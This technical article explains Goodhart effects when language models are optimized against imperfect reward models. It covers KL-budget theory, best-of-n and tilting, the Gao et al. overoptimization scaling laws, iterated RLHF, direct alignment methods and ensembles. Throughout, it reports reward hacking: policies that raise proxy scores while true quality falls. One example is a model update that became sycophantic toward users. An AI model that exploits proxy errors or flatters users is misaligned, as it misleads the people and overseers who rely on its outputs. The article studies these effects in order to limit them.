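# How far an imperfect proxy can be optimized: Goodhart effects under limited and KL-regularized optimization

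## Proxy scores, true value and how the amount of optimization is measured

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. It comes from a remark about monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975, and it now applies to almost any system optimized for a score in place of what its designer wants. Language models are a common case. Developers want outputs that an expert would approve of, but expert judgement is slow and expensive, so they train the model against a cheaper substitute. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical notes as an example. A physician can review some drafted notes but not every note produced in a training run, so a second language model acts as the judge. The judge's scores may match the physician's on nearly every note the model ordinarily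 writes but be too high on a few strange ones. Training then makes the model more likely to write the strange ones.

An imperfect score can still be useful if it isn't optimized too far. Using an imperfect judge to choose the better of two drafts usually helps, but using it to choose the best of a million may select a draft that the judge wrongly rates highly. Somewhere in between, more optimization stops helping. Finding that point requires a way to measure the amount of optimization and a rule that relates this amount to what the designer wants.

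The *proxy*, U, is the score that the optimizer targets. The *true value*, V, is what the designer wants. Both assign a number to each outcome, which might be one whole response to a prompt, and the difference X = U − V is the *proxy error*. The *base policy*, π0, is the distribution of behaviour before optimization, for instance a language model before training on the proxy. In many systems the proxy is a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Because human ratings are too expensive to collect in bulk, experimenters often use a large reward model, called the *gold reward model*, in place of true value.

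*Overoptimization* is continuing to optimize when doing so raises the proxy score but lowers true value. The *turning point* is the amount of optimization at which true value peaks. The *break-even point* is the amount at which true value has fallen back to the base policy's level, beyond which the result is worse than not optimizing at all.

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the reasons proxies fail into four kinds. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is true value plus noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects for favorable noise, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In *extremal* Goodhart, strong optimization reaches unusual outcomes, where the proxy relates to true value differently than it does among ordinary outcomes. In *causal* Goodhart, the two are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise true value, just as carrying an umbrella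 does not bring rain. In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with its own aims manipulates the proxy.

The basketball and umbrella examples come from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). Demski and Garrabrant expect regressional Goodhart to appear first as optimization increases, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial Goodhart. If they are right, a proxy that behaves well under weak optimization may still fail in the later ways under stronger optimization.

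### Measuring optimization in nats

The proxy score could itself serve as the measure of how hard someone has optimized, but its scale is arbitrary and differs from one reward model to the next. Most of the literature instead measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. For an optimized policy π, the *density ratio* w(x) = π(x)/π0(x) is how many times more likely outcome x has become. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average of its logarithm under the optimized policy:

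KL(π‖π0) = Eπ[log(π(x)/π0(x))]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the base policy except that it keeps only outcomes from a set that the base policy lands in with probability p. Its divergence from the base policy is log(1/p) nats. Keeping the better half of outcomes gives a divergence of 0.7 nats, and keeping one in a thousand gives 6.9. A *KL budget*, K, is the largest divergence allowed.

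What is the best use of a budget, if the only aim is a high proxy score? The answer is *exponential tilting*, which reweights the base policy by exp(λU):

πλ(x) = π0(x) exp(λU(x)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = E0[exp(λU)]

Here E0 is the average under π0, and Eλ will be the average under πλ. The number λ sets the strength of optimization. At λ = 0 nothing has changed, and as λ grows the policy piles up on the highest-scoring outcomes. The proof that tilting is optimal takes one line. Substituting the definition of πλ into KL(π‖πλ) and rearranging gives, for any policy π,

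λEπ[U] − KL(π‖π0) = log Z(λ) − KL(π‖πλ)

Up to a factor of λ, the left side is the proxy score minus a KL penalty of strength 1/λ, which is the objective developers usually maximize when they train language models on human feedback. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies coincide, so the right side is largest exactly when π = πλ. Therefore, no policy with the same divergence from π0 as πλ can have a higher expected proxy score. The theory describes this optimum, which real training only approximates.

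The simplest practical method is *best-of-n*: draw n samples from the base policy and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence has a well-known formula,

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula can be derived by replacing each sample's proxy score with its rank r, the fraction of base-policy outcomes that score below it. Under the base policy, ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, so the highest of n independent draws has density n·r^(n−1). Because the base density is 1, this is also the density ratio, and the divergence is the average of log n + (n−1) log r under the best-of-n policy. The average of log r under that policy is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

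Divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. It is 1.8 nats for best-of-16, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000, so the last sixtyfold increase in samples adds about four nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the last two values of n in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitting their curves on data up to n = 1,000 and then testing the prediction at 60,000.

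*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most always return the good output, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula overshoots because the same output can be sampled more than once. If no single output has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so it is negligible for long free-form responses and moderate n but can be large for short answers, such as a yes or no. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to infinite output spaces and found that equality holds when proxy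 scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function and no two outputs share a score.

Best-of-n and tilting are closely related. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that sampling from the exact tilt is infeasible for a language model, because computing Z(λ) requires summing over every possible continuation. They studied a variant of best-of-n in which the number of samples follows a Poisson distribution. They found that, with uniformly distributed proxy scores, this variant needs at most 0.007 nats more than the exact tilt to reach the same expected proxy score. Conclusions about tilting should therefore apply fairly well to methods that people can run.

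KL divergence is a flawed measure of optimization because it counts every change in behaviour, whether or not the change bears on the proxy. A policy can accumulate a large divergence without changing U or V, while a very small, well-aimed change can matter a great deal. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization, and they advised against using KL to compare different methods.

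### Why true value rises first, and when it turns

Increase λ a little. What happens to true value? Its expectation under the tilted policy is

Eλ[V] = E0[V exp(λU)] / E0[exp(λU)]

and differentiating this quotient with respect to λ gives Eλ[UV] − Eλ[U]Eλ[V]. In other words,

dEλ[V]/dλ = Covλ(U, V)

where the covariance is taken among the outcomes that the current tilted policy produces. This identity governs everything that tilting does to true value. Putting U in place of V shows that the proxy rises at a rate equal to its own variance, which is never negative, so the proxy always looks as if things are going well. True value has no such guarantee. It rises while the covariance is positive, peaks where the covariance reaches zero, and falls once the covariance is negative. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states this split as a general condition for the proxy to improve while true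 value stalls or declines.

For any optimized policy π, tilted or not, the gain in true value over the base policy equals Cov0(V, w), where w is the density ratio of π to the base policy. This follows because Eπ[V] = E0[wV] and w averages to 1 under the base policy. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives this identity for tilted policies. Optimization therefore raises true value exactly when the outcomes it makes more likely are, on balance, the better ones.

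At the start of optimization, the relevant covariance is the one under the base policy. If it is positive, a small enough step must help. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) proves a matching result for a wider family of reweightings, using the covariance under a modified version of the base distribution.

The size of the first gains follows from one more derivative. The divergence of the tilted policy is λEλ[U] − log Z(λ), and its derivative with respect to λ is λVarλ(U). For small λ, then, K ≈ λ²σU²/2, where σU is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. Solving for λ and multiplying by Cov0(U, V) gives

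gain in true value ≈ ρσ√(2K)

where ρ is the correlation between U and V under the base policy and σ is the standard deviation of V. The square root makes the first fraction of a nat the most productive. With a mediocre correlation of 0.5, a tenth of a nat already buys about 0.22 standard deviations of true value, and doubling that gain takes four times the divergence.

If U and V are jointly normal, this formula is exact at every K. Tilting a joint normal distribution shifts its mean but does not change its covariances, so the covariance never reaches zero and true value never starts to fall. A downturn can therefore occur only if U and V are not jointly normal.

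Since V = U − X, the covariance that determines how true value changes with λ equals Varλ(U) − Covλ(U, X). True value stops rising when Covλ(U, X) reaches Varλ(U), which means that differences in proxy score among the current outputs reflect, on average, only error. Random noise does not cause this. If X is independent of V under the base policy, the tilt exp(λU) factors into exp(λV) times exp(λX), so V and X stay independent under every πλ and the covariance equals Varλ(V). Because a variance cannot be negative, the noise wastes some of the optimization but never makes true value fall.

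Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They showed that if the true value V is normally distributed and the noise X is independent and normal, expected true value rises by Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) for each extra unit of proxy score, which is always positive. In their experiments, true value rose and then fell, so they attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. They considered their GPT-3 models too weak for adversarial Goodhart.

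The independence argument assumes that Z(λ) is finite. When the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, Z(λ) is infinite, so the tilt does not exist. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error determines whether extreme optimization is useless or harmful.

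Optimizing against a judge with a small average error can do harm from the first step. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model that gives a bad output with small probability ε and a good one otherwise. True value V is 0 for the good output and −1 for the bad ones, while the judge's score U is 0 for the good output and γ > 0 for the bad ones. Under the base policy the judge's mean squared error is ε(1+γ)², which is tiny when ε is tiny, and someone who checked the judge on typical outputs would probably approve it. Yet the covariance of U and V is −γε(1−ε), which is negative, so any amount of optimization lowers true value. The effect of optimization depends on whether the judge ranks outputs correctly where their true values differ, and here it ranks every bad output above the good one.

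Khalaf and colleagues, who call the turning point the "hacking threshold", list four shapes that the curve of true value can take: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and steady decline. They also state a theorem that these are the only possibilities for best-of-n and tilting, with at most one turn, but this cannot be right in general. Suppose outcomes are ranked by proxy score, and true value is 0 for the bottom nine tenths, 1 from there to the top thousandth, 0 from there to the top hundred-thousandth, and 1 above that. Expected true value under best-of-n is then about 0.10 at n = 1, 0.91 at n = 100, 0.10 again at n = 10,000 and almost 1 at n = 10 million. The covariance can change sign as often as the relation between proxy and true value reverses as the proxy score rises. A single peak is a reasonable guess for a real proxy, but it is an assumption about how true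 value varies with the proxy, and the method of optimization does not guarantee it.

### A ceiling on how far true value can move

The covariance identity requires knowledge of how U and V relate under policies that nobody has run yet. A cruder result needs no knowledge of the proxy at all. Suppose V is *sub-Gaussian* under the base policy with parameter σ, which means that for every real t

E0[exp(t(V − E0[V]))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2)

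Roughly, the tails of V are no fatter than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. (This σ is never smaller than the standard deviation of V, and for a normal distribution the two are equal.) Then any policy within a KL budget K satisfies

|Eπ[V] − E0[V]| ≤ σ√(2K)

The proof starts from the entropy inequality: for any function f, Eπ[f] ≤ KL(π‖π0) + log E0[exp(f)]. This is the rearrangement that showed tilting to be optimal, with f in place of λU and the nonnegative term KL(π‖πλ) dropped. Take f = t(V − E0[V]) for some positive t. The sub-Gaussian condition bounds the logarithm by t²σ²/2, and dividing through by t leaves

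Eπ[V] − E0[V] ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Applying the same argument to −V bounds the fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses this proof to bound the rise, and Mroueh derives the two-sided bound from transportation inequalities.

The bound applies to any quantity that is sub-Gaussian under the base policy, including the proxy. Mroueh therefore interprets the roughly square-root growth of proxy scores in experiments as an information-theoretic limit that no algorithm can exceed. The bound is also tight, since tilting gains exactly σ√(2K) when V is normal and the proxy is V itself. Tilting on an imperfect proxy initially gains a fraction ρ of that.

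For a designer worried about harm, the useful half of the bound is the lower one, which guarantees that true value drops by no more than σ√(2K), however flawed the proxy is. A quantity confined to an interval of length L is sub-Gaussian with σ at most L/2, so if true value runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.02 nats limits the loss to at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, the whole range, so the bound gives no protection. Best-of-n passes 2 nats at n = 20, by the formula above.

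The condition on V is also demanding. If the base policy has a small chance of a disastrous outcome, σ has to be large enough to cover that outcome, which lowers the floor.

### A worked example with three outcomes

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example in which a model has three possible outputs. The proxy is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature that the third output has a lot of.

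| Output | Base probability | True value V | Proxy U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks A and B in the right order but wrongly places C, the worst output, slightly above both. Because C is rare, this error has little effect on the correlation between U and V under the base policy, which is 0.88. Gans calculates that the base policy's expected true value is 0.743 and notes that it must end at 0.4 when optimization is strong enough that the policy almost always outputs C. The tilting formula gives the expected true value at the levels of optimization in between.

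| λ | KL (nats) | Expected proxy | Expected true value | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.789 | 3% |
| 29 | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 7% |
| 60 | 0.73 | 0.622 | 0.840 | 12% |
| 121 | 1.10 | 0.626 | 0.743 | 31% |
| 250 | 3.05 | 0.637 | 0.471 | 86% |
| no limit | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 100% |

At first the tilt mostly moves probability from B to A, as the designer wants. True value peaks at 0.862 at λ ≈ 29, when B has less than 2% of the probability left. After that, raising the proxy further requires moving probability from A to C, which lowers true value. True value is back at its starting level at λ ≈ 121, after 1.10 nats.

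The small-step formula is accurate early on but later overestimates the gain in true value. At 0.06 nats it predicts a gain of 0.047, and the actual gain is 0.046. At the turning point it predicts 0.150, but the actual gain is 0.119. At the break-even point it predicts 0.203, but the actual gain is zero. The general bound holds throughout but is loose. With σ = 0.25, it allows true value to change by up to 0.27 at the turning point, more than twice the actual change.

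This example is one of the simplest possible cases of extremal Goodhart. U and V assign the same values to the three outputs throughout, but their correlation falls from 0.88 under the base policy to almost exactly −1 at the break-even point, because by then the policy produces only A and C, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

The loss of true value is hard to detect from the proxy score, which rises by 0.067 before the turning point and by only 0.007 more before break-even. The whole benefit therefore disappears during what would look like a plateau on a training chart. Labeling outputs from the base policy beforehand may not help much either, because a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no C, and the labeler would then conclude that the proxy ranks everything correctly.

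Best-of-n behaves much the same way. Expected true value peaks at 0.844 at n = 4, falls to 0.762 by n = 16, and is below the base policy's level from n = 19 onward. Because there are only three possible outputs, samples repeat often and the standard formula overestimates the divergence, as Beirami and colleagues would predict. The formula gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, where the actual divergence is 0.47, and 2.00 nats at n = 19, where it is 1.11. A designer who set a limit of 1.10 nats and relied on the formula would stop at n = 7, which is past the peak but well before true value falls below the base policy's level.

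## Measuring how true value rises and falls under a learned reward model

The three-output example listed a true value for every output, so finding its turning point took only arithmetic. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of true values to trace the curve.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. For the base policy, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters on human demonstrations. They sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt and always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They held back 10% for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.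 They then optimized the policy against one proxy at a time and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

All scores are shifted so that the base policy averages zero, and the gold scores are scaled to a variance of one. A gold score of 0.5 is therefore a gain of half a standard deviation over the base policy, and the break-even point is where the gold score returns to zero.

They used two optimizers, best-of-n and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses and makes the higher-scoring ones slightly more likely. Most of their PPO runs had no KL penalty. For best-of-n, drawing n new responses for every point on the curve would be wasteful, so they drew one pool of N responses per prompt and averaged over all subsets of size n, which gives the whole curve up to n = N. The average is easy to compute because, when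 the pool is sorted by proxy score from lowest to highest, the response in position i has the highest proxy score in a fraction C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n) of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

On a single prompt, the gold score can change erratically as optimization increases. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge. A clear curve appears only in the average over many prompts, and even the gold model makes mistakes that a person would not.

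Gao and colleagues point out that the labels people give can differ from what they want, an error this procedure cannot detect because it treats the gold score as true value. The gold and proxy models may also share mistakes, in which case the gold score stays high after people would have noticed a decline. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes an alternative in which Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimized against the first model and scored the results with the second. This method exposes errors specific to one reward model but misses any bias present in all of the data.

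Such a bias can persist in a released model. Lambert reports that OpenAI trained an April 2025 update of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model agreed with almost anything a user said. OpenAI released it because offline benchmarks looked good and users preferred it in trial comparisons. It withdrew the update three days later.

### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d = √KL. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

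R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n form came from data up to n = 1,000 and predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. This is better evidence than a close fit to data already in hand, although it covers an extension of only four nats.

In both forms, the gold score returns to zero at a fixed multiple of the distance at which it peaks. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope α − 2βd is zero, and returns to zero at d = α/β. This is twice the peak distance, or 4 times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it peaks when log d = α/β − 1, where the slope α − β − β log d is zero, and returns to zero when log d = α/β. This is e times the peak distance, or e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL.

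Each curve also has a fixed shape relative to its peak. If r is the KL divided by its value at the peak, the gold score as a fraction of its maximum is 2√r − r for best-of-n and √r(1 − ½ log r) for reinforcement learning.

| KL relative to the turning point | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
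| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

The peak is broad, so stopping well short of it loses little of the gain. If the peak for best-of-n were at 6 nats, which takes about 1,100 samples, 54 samples would give 91% of the peak gain.

The peak height is α²/(4β) for best-of-n and β times the turning-point distance for reinforcement learning. (In the original paper, the caption to the plot of peak gold scores gives α/(2β), which is the position of the peak.) Gao and colleagues do not list the KL at which each curve peaks, so it can only be estimated roughly from plots with square-root axes. Lambert's reading of the plots is that reinforcement learning uses about ten times more KL than best-of-n, and that with larger proxies the gold score peaks later and turns down more gently.

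The reinforcement learning form, d(α − β log d), fails near zero because its slope there is infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. It also conflicts with the ceiling σ√(2K) on any change in true value. The ceiling is a fixed multiple of d, but the factor α − β log d grows without limit as d shrinks, so the form exceeds the ceiling when d is small enough. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope at zero, but it extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power of d, which adds a parameter, but the best-fitting exponents were so small that the power behaved like a logarithm.

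Both forms must also fail at large KL if the gold score is sub-Gaussian under the base policy, because the same bound limits how far true value can fall, and both curves eventually fall faster than it allows. They are still good descriptions of the range that the experiments covered.

### What moves the turning point

With the policy and the data held fixed, the best-of-n coefficients followed roughly logarithmic trends as the proxy grew, with β falling. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy, so only β had to change. The reinforcement learning turning point is at a KL of exp(2α/β − 2), so an increase in α/β from 3 to 3.5 multiplies that KL by e, or about 2.7. The same increase multiplies the best-of-n turning point, α²/(4β²), by only 1.4. A small error in the fitted coefficients can therefore produce a large error in the predicted turning point, especially for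 reinforcement learning.

More training data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no clean trend, and finding a law for the effect of data size required later work. Gao and colleagues did find that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data did not help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons brought the validation loss to 0.684, against 0.693 for random guessing, while one pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, although the team had other internal results that disagreed.

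They also suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of size, and found weak support for this. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found a counterexample among reward models that differed only in their random seed. The one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while some with lower losses were. Validation loss is an average over ordinary responses, so it can miss errors on the few responses that optimization selects.

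Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off either. A stronger penalty made PPO settle at a lower KL, but the gold score at any given KL stayed the same, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, as the theory of tilting predicts, but without measurably raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves from the most recent policy, and they could not explain why this indirect limit led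 to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

PPO uses much more KL than best-of-n because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, which makes KL grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. We therefore can't infer the right KL limit for PPO from the right limit for best-of-n. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, though PPO starts with a larger gap between the two scores and reaches a higher peak gold score.

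### Interpreting the coefficients

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to two of the four kinds of Goodhart effect. Proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d. They take the difference between the proxy's slope and the gold score's smaller initial slope, α, as the amount of regressional Goodhart. The β term, which makes the gold score turn down, mostly reflects extremal Goodhart. On this reading, β falls as proxies grow because larger proxies are more robust on unfamiliar responses.

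This interpretation of α is imprecise. Causal Goodhart would also reduce the initial slope, and the experiments could not separate its effect from that of noise. The difference in slopes is also only a rough measure, because the proxy scores were not quite linear in d and a straight line fitted them poorly under best-of-n.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers often collect new comparisons on the optimized policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. The reinforcement learning form gives a prediction for this, if α and β stay the same in every round and the distances d add up. Dividing a total distance d into k rounds of d/k gives

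R = k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With k rounds, retraining adds βd log k to the gold score. This reduces the loss from β but not the loss already present in α. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for large k, when each round becomes very short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each round they labeled new responses to 1,000 instructions and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvements leveled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Beyond a KL of about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score was negative, while the scores of policies trained against later reward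 models stayed positive at high KL. If zero marks the base policy's level, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the ratio of 7.4 would put the first-round turning point near 27 nats, though this is a rough inference from a curve fitted to different models.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting from the base policy each time gave the best results. More data explains part of this gain but cannot explain all of it, because training only on the newest comparisons also did much better than a single round.

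When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its responses, which leaves later rounds little to select from. Starting each round from a mixture of the old and new policies' weights gave steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. This is consistent with the formula for k rounds, in which a round that passes its own break-even point contributes a loss, and several such rounds add up to a larger one. For retraining to help, each round has to stop before that point.

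### Methods without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model. They rely on solving the tilting formula for U, which shows that λU is, up to a constant, the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the base policy's. Any policy therefore has an implicit proxy, and developers can adjust the policy directly until that proxy agrees with people's comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these methods also overoptimize.

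They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods (direct preference optimization, or DPO; IPO; and SLiC) that differ in their loss functions. They tried seven penalty strengths for each model size and method, and measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the one in the dataset. With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with weak penalties often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

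The reinforcement learning form fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, which is the best-of-n form, did about as well. These data confirm the rise and fall but don't show which form is right, or whether break-even comes at 4 or 7.4 times the KL at the turning point.

The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Policy size had only a weak effect in the earlier experiments, but here the policy also supplies the proxy, so a larger policy means a larger proxy. Penalizing length, a feature that these methods often exploit, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. The usual training statistics did not reveal the decline either. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the implicit proxy's accuracy on comparisons were only weakly related to the win rate.

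Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. There are three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison that favors the first over the second and another that favors the second over the first. The training loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two equal probability. It can do this by splitting all the probability evenly between them, or by putting almost all of it on the third response, which nobody rated. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible responses, so many policies can reach a low loss while favoring responses that nobody rated.

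### Label noise and ensembles

Coste and colleagues repeated the original experiment with open models: a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They reproduced the main trends with reward-model size and data size. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to make them more like those of human annotators, who typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time.

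True value visibly declined under best-of-n when the labels were noisy, but with clean labels any decline was hard to see even at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Turning points evidently do not carry over from one set of models and data to another, even when the procedure is nearly the same.

They then replaced the single proxy with an ensemble of five reward models that differed only in random seed. Averaging the five scores still led to overoptimization under best-of-n with noisy labels, but taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average did not. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score under best-of-n by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

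Under PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also lost a significant part of the gain. While the ensemble changes the proxy, these results agree with the earlier finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping.

Taking the lowest of the five reward models' scores works as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so they may all overrate the same responses. The experiments show that many errors were specific to one model, but they cannot rule out shared errors that would appear under stronger optimization.

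### Measurements on newer models and other proxies

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across methods and model sizes. Recent measurements mostly support this, with some exceptions at both ends of the curve.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports the largest recent version of the gold-model experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. It applied both best-of-n and exponential tilting to the same pools of responses. The choice of method made little difference to how peak gold scores depended on the amount of training data.

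*GRAM* (2025) compared PPO with best-of-n, using reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. PPO exploited the reward models more, and with the standard ones the gold score began to fall early in training. *APLOT* (2025) reports that the gold score rose steadily when best-of-n used a reward model to select responses from Qwen2.5 models, with a 27-billion-parameter gold model. That test stopped at n = 405, a KL divergence of about 5 nats. The gold score should peak later with a more robust proxy, so the test was too short to show whether it would eventually fall.

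All of these experiments use one model to judge another. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a test with human evaluators, who rated the PPO policy as improved after 79 training steps and severely worse by step 158, although the proxy score rose throughout. Two checkpoints are too few to locate the peak, but the human ratings show that the rise and fall is more than a disagreement between two reward models.

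The same thing happens when the proxy is a rubric, a list of criteria that a model uses to grade each response. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy was trained on medical questions and tested on a different medical benchmark. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points, so the final gold score was about 28%. On science questions, the gold score fell more steeply, by 22 points within 600 steps.

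Sometimes the proxy rises while true value stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an experiment that optimized a prompt for finding defects without changing the model's weights. One change to the prompt raised the agreement between the model's explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating their wording, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

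*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Accuracy fell from the first checkpoint onward. On 84 held-out questions, it was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy score rose. By the end of training, the model had lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

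The KL logged at step 45 was only 0.007 nats, which almost certainly doesn't measure the divergence of whole responses. If it did, then because accuracy lies between 0 and 1, the bound σ√(2K) with σ = 0.5 would limit the change in accuracy to about 6 percentage points. Training software often logs the average KL per token instead, and 0.007 nats per token comes to about 2 nats over a 300-token answer.

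Coste and colleagues estimated KL differently, by averaging half the squared log ratio, which is accurate only when the policy has barely changed. If a policy keeps only the top 0.1% of outcomes, its true KL is 6.9 nats, but this formula applied to whole responses would give 24. A turning point reported in nats is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used, and a KL limit copied from a published plot could be wrong by a large factor.

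## Choosing how far to optimize

Turning points differ between setups, so a designer has to find the right amount of optimization for each new system. Designers usually know at least one of three things: how many comparisons the reward model was trained on, how wrong the proxy could be, or the true scores of a small sample of outputs. Researchers have based a stopping rule on each.

### Using the amount of preference data

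Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons withstand more optimization, but they found no law for the effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, derives one from a simple model. The true value of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p, regardless of its value. The designer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the values nor the prompt. The base policy knows nothing about the values, so its expected true value is μ. Any policy that uses the comparisons and keeps to a KL budget K then satisfies

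gain in true value ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

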